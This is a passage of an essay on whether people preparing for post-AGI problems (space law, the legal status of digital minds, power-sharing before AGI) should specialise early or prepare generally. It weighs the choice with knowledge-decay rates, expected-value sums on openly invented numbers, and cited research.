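The rates are based on Cook's personal guesses. He says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five. The rates are probably only slightly better than numbers made up for an example.

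A constant yearly rate is also doubtful in an intelligence explosion. If knowledge ages with technological progress rather than with time, it ages as much in a year containing ten years of progress as it would in ten ordinary years. At 3% per ordinary year, a specialist who was fully up to date when such an explosion began would fail the two-month test about seven months later. A slower explosion would give her more time. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that AI will probably take off more slowly if it arrives later, which would make it easier for institutions to respond. A long wait could therefore both lower s and lengthen W.

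### Repairing old knowledge

The relearning condition assumes that replacing a tenth of a subject takes a tenth as long as learning all of it. Mincer and Ofek (1980), in *Interrupted Work Careers*, give a reason to think it could take less. They followed American married women who left work and later returned. After one or two years away, the women's real hourly wages were 9% lower than when they left, and after five or six years they were 27% lower. But their wages then grew quickly. Each year away lowered wages by 3.3% to 7.6% just after the return but by only about 1% in the long run, not counting the effect of the experience they had missed.

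Mincer and Ofek's explanation is that people can repair an eroded skill more easily than they can build it from nothing. They add that a few defective parts can greatly reduce the whole skill's value until the person repairs them. If this applies to specialists, then even with 90% survival a specialist could be nearly useless on the first day and fully competent a few weeks later. If repair took a third as long as first learning, even s = 0.5 would pass the two-month test.

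The wages may have other explanations. For example, some of the women may have taken the first job available and then found one that suited them better. The women were also mostly recovering skills they had stopped using, whereas a specialist in digital minds may have to give up beliefs that have become false. Entrenchment could make that slower than learning the subject from scratch.

### Choosing between two bets

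Being ready in time is no use if the problem never arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that specialised study is worth 10 if its problem arrives and the knowledge holds. The chance of arrival is 0.3, and s, treated here as the chance that the knowledge holds, is 0.4. The expected value of specialised study is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2. General preparation is worth 2 if it proves useful, and it has a 0.9 chance of doing so, which gives an expected value of 1.8. With the other numbers unchanged, specialised study has the higher expected value only if s is above 0.6.

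The chance that the problem arrives matters just as much. If it were below 0.18, general preparation would be better even if the specialist kept all her knowledge. A specialist who has kept exactly 60% of her knowledge still needs 4.8 months to catch up, so with a two-month window she might gain much less than the bet assumes.

The comparison also favours general preparation because it leaves out any loss of value over time. Cook and Corlouer guess that influence over the development of AI has a half-life of 2.8 years, with a 90% range from about three months to nearly five years, partly because the companies that people have influence over may fall behind. With a half-life of 2.8 years, about 8% of the influence is left after ten years. If general preparation consisted entirely of such influence and nobody renewed it, its value would fall from 1.8 to 0.15 in that time, and specialised study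 would be worth more with an s of just 0.05. General preparation is therefore the safer choice only if it consists mostly of judgement that lasts, or if people keep up their contacts.

Specialising can be worthwhile even if specialised knowledge goes out of date faster. Deming and Noray found that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and still earned about 33% more at 50. But those graduates could use their knowledge as soon as they started work, while a specialist in digital minds may have to wait decades to use hers.

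### Why a field can take bets that a person can't

Somebody who divided 12 months equally among six problems would need ten more months to master any one of them, and so would be too late for any problem with a short window. Six people could instead master one problem each. In the invented example, each of them would have a 70% chance of never seeing her problem arrive. That is a poor prospect for one person's career, but it is acceptable for a field that needs somebody ready when one of the six problems arrives.

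Cotton-Barratt (2015) says in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look wasted afterwards. A funder who wants specialists to study unlikely problems may therefore have to offer them long contracts, or a way into other work if their expertise is never needed.

Spreading specialists across several problems protects a field from choosing the wrong one, but not from being wrong about when AGI will arrive or how fast it will advance. If AGI doesn't come for a century, none of the six problems will arise in time for these specialists to use their expertise. If it comes with an intelligence explosion, several may arise in the same year, and a field with only one excellent team won't have time to move it from one problem to the next.

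Spreading also makes sense because each additional person on a problem usually adds less. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of a little extra work on a problem is proportional to:

p × n ÷ r

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total relevant work people will have done by the time they need a solution. n plays much the same role as the survival share. Cotton-Barratt divides by r because he assumes that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. On that assumption, going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from 10 to 20.

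Cook and Corlouer assume something similar about money, with research growing in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.3. If that held for people, the first specialist would add about 16 times as much as the tenth. The first can work out which questions matter and which existing laws apply, while the tenth mostly refines other people's answers. (A problem that needs a lawyer, an engineer and a diplomat together is an exception, because the third person may be worth more than the first.)

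In the invented bet, specialised study has to be worth at least 6 to match general preparation, even if all the knowledge survives. If the first specialist's work is worth 10 and the second's is worth 5, the second would do better to prepare generally. But general preparation has diminishing returns too. A movement with 100 capable generalists and nobody who knows space law would probably gain more from its first space lawyer than from its 101st generalist.

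Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates to use in his formula, so that he could compare work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes extra work on early arrival about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. When he assumed instead that work done now attracts more people later, he found work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

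The individual estimates varied widely. Using the lowest answer to each of the three questions gives a result of 0.12 instead of 3, and using the highest gives 153. Replacing invented inputs with these estimates provides a better formula and a list of things to estimate, but hardly a more reliable answer.

### Harm, prevention and side benefits

Knowledge that fails is worth nothing in the invented bet, but it could do harm if officials follow a confident specialist whose knowledge is out of date. If that harm is 5 whenever the problem arrives and the knowledge doesn't hold, the break-even s rises from 0.6 to 0.73.

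Ord and Dafoe both suggest that specific work can also produce general assets that people may not get in any other way. If a specialist picks up a third of the benefit of general preparation while studying her problem, the break-even s falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This equals the survival share in the example, so the two bets would be equally good. Since a fairly small side benefit is enough to change the answer, it is important to know how much judgement people gain from studying one hard problem.

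Early work can change which problems arise, but the bet doesn't count prevention as a success. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of restricting which digital minds people may create. If a specialist persuaded governments to ban the kinds most likely to suffer, the hardest legal questions about them might never come up. Her problem would count as one that never arrived, even though she had done more good than most specialists whose problems arrived. Conversely, someone who publicised how much a country could gain by seizing resources in space might start the race she had hoped to prevent.

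### Guesses for the three problems

The ranges below are guesses, with T again at 12 months.

| Problem | Survival share | Months to catch up | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space treaty in the next few years | 0.8–0.95 | 0.6–2.4 | 1–3 years |
| Space rules after AGI | 0.3–0.7 | 3.6–8.4 | 1 month to 2 years |
| Legal status of digital minds | 0.2–0.6 | 4.8–9.6 | 3 months to 2 years |
| Power-sharing before AGI | 0.7–0.9 | 1.2–3.6 | 1–6 months |

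Existing treaties and the interests of today's governments won't change much before the next round of space talks, so most of what a specialist knows should still apply. But the talks would probably last long enough for a good diplomat to learn the subject from scratch. The specialist's advantage is more likely to come from her contacts and reputation than from her head start in reading.

Rules for a later space economy are harder to prepare for, mainly because self-copying machines could overturn most of what a specialist knows about costs. The time available to set rules could also end abruptly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun gives out enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. Because nothing travels faster than light, rivals might be unable to catch probes that had already left. A specialist who needed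 six months to update her knowledge would be little help if the first launch were a month away, so her best contribution would be a rule that delays launches.

For digital minds, the low end of the range applies to systems that split and merge too often to count, and the high end to systems separate enough for company law to be a good guide. Courts are slow, which gives specialists time, but a government might have to rule on a mass deletion within weeks. Some related questions could come up before AGI, such as whether a country must hand over a rogue AI agent that has crossed its border. Specialists could then use their knowledge earlier and have a chance to correct it.

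This is also the only case with a published estimate of arrival. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimates of the chance that somebody will have created a digital mind were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The calculation here places each arrival about halfway between these dates and leaves out the 4.5% chance the experts gave to digital minds existing by 2025. With the payoffs from the invented bet, studying the subject in 2026 is worth about 3.9 if knowledge loses 3% of its value a year, 1.6 at 16% and 1.4 at 20%, compared with 1.8 for general preparation. At 16%, about two-thirds of the value comes from the chance that digital minds arrive by 2030.

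So the case for specialising in digital minds now depends heavily on their arriving early, unless knowledge about them stays useful for a long time. However, the survey covered only when such minds would exist. Governments could have to make decisions about them sooner, if enough people believe that an AI system is conscious, whether or not it is.

Power-sharing fits the relearning condition best. Most of the knowledge should survive, because the bargain would be made before AGI. Rivals might have only a few months between taking the danger seriously and one of them pulling ahead, too little time for a newcomer to learn arms control and the politics of both sides. The survival share would be lower, perhaps 0.4 to 0.6, if AI made promises enforceable before the talks began. The greater risk is that the talks never happen. With the payoffs from the invented bet and s = 0.8, specialising is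 worthwhile only if the chance of serious talks is above about 23%.
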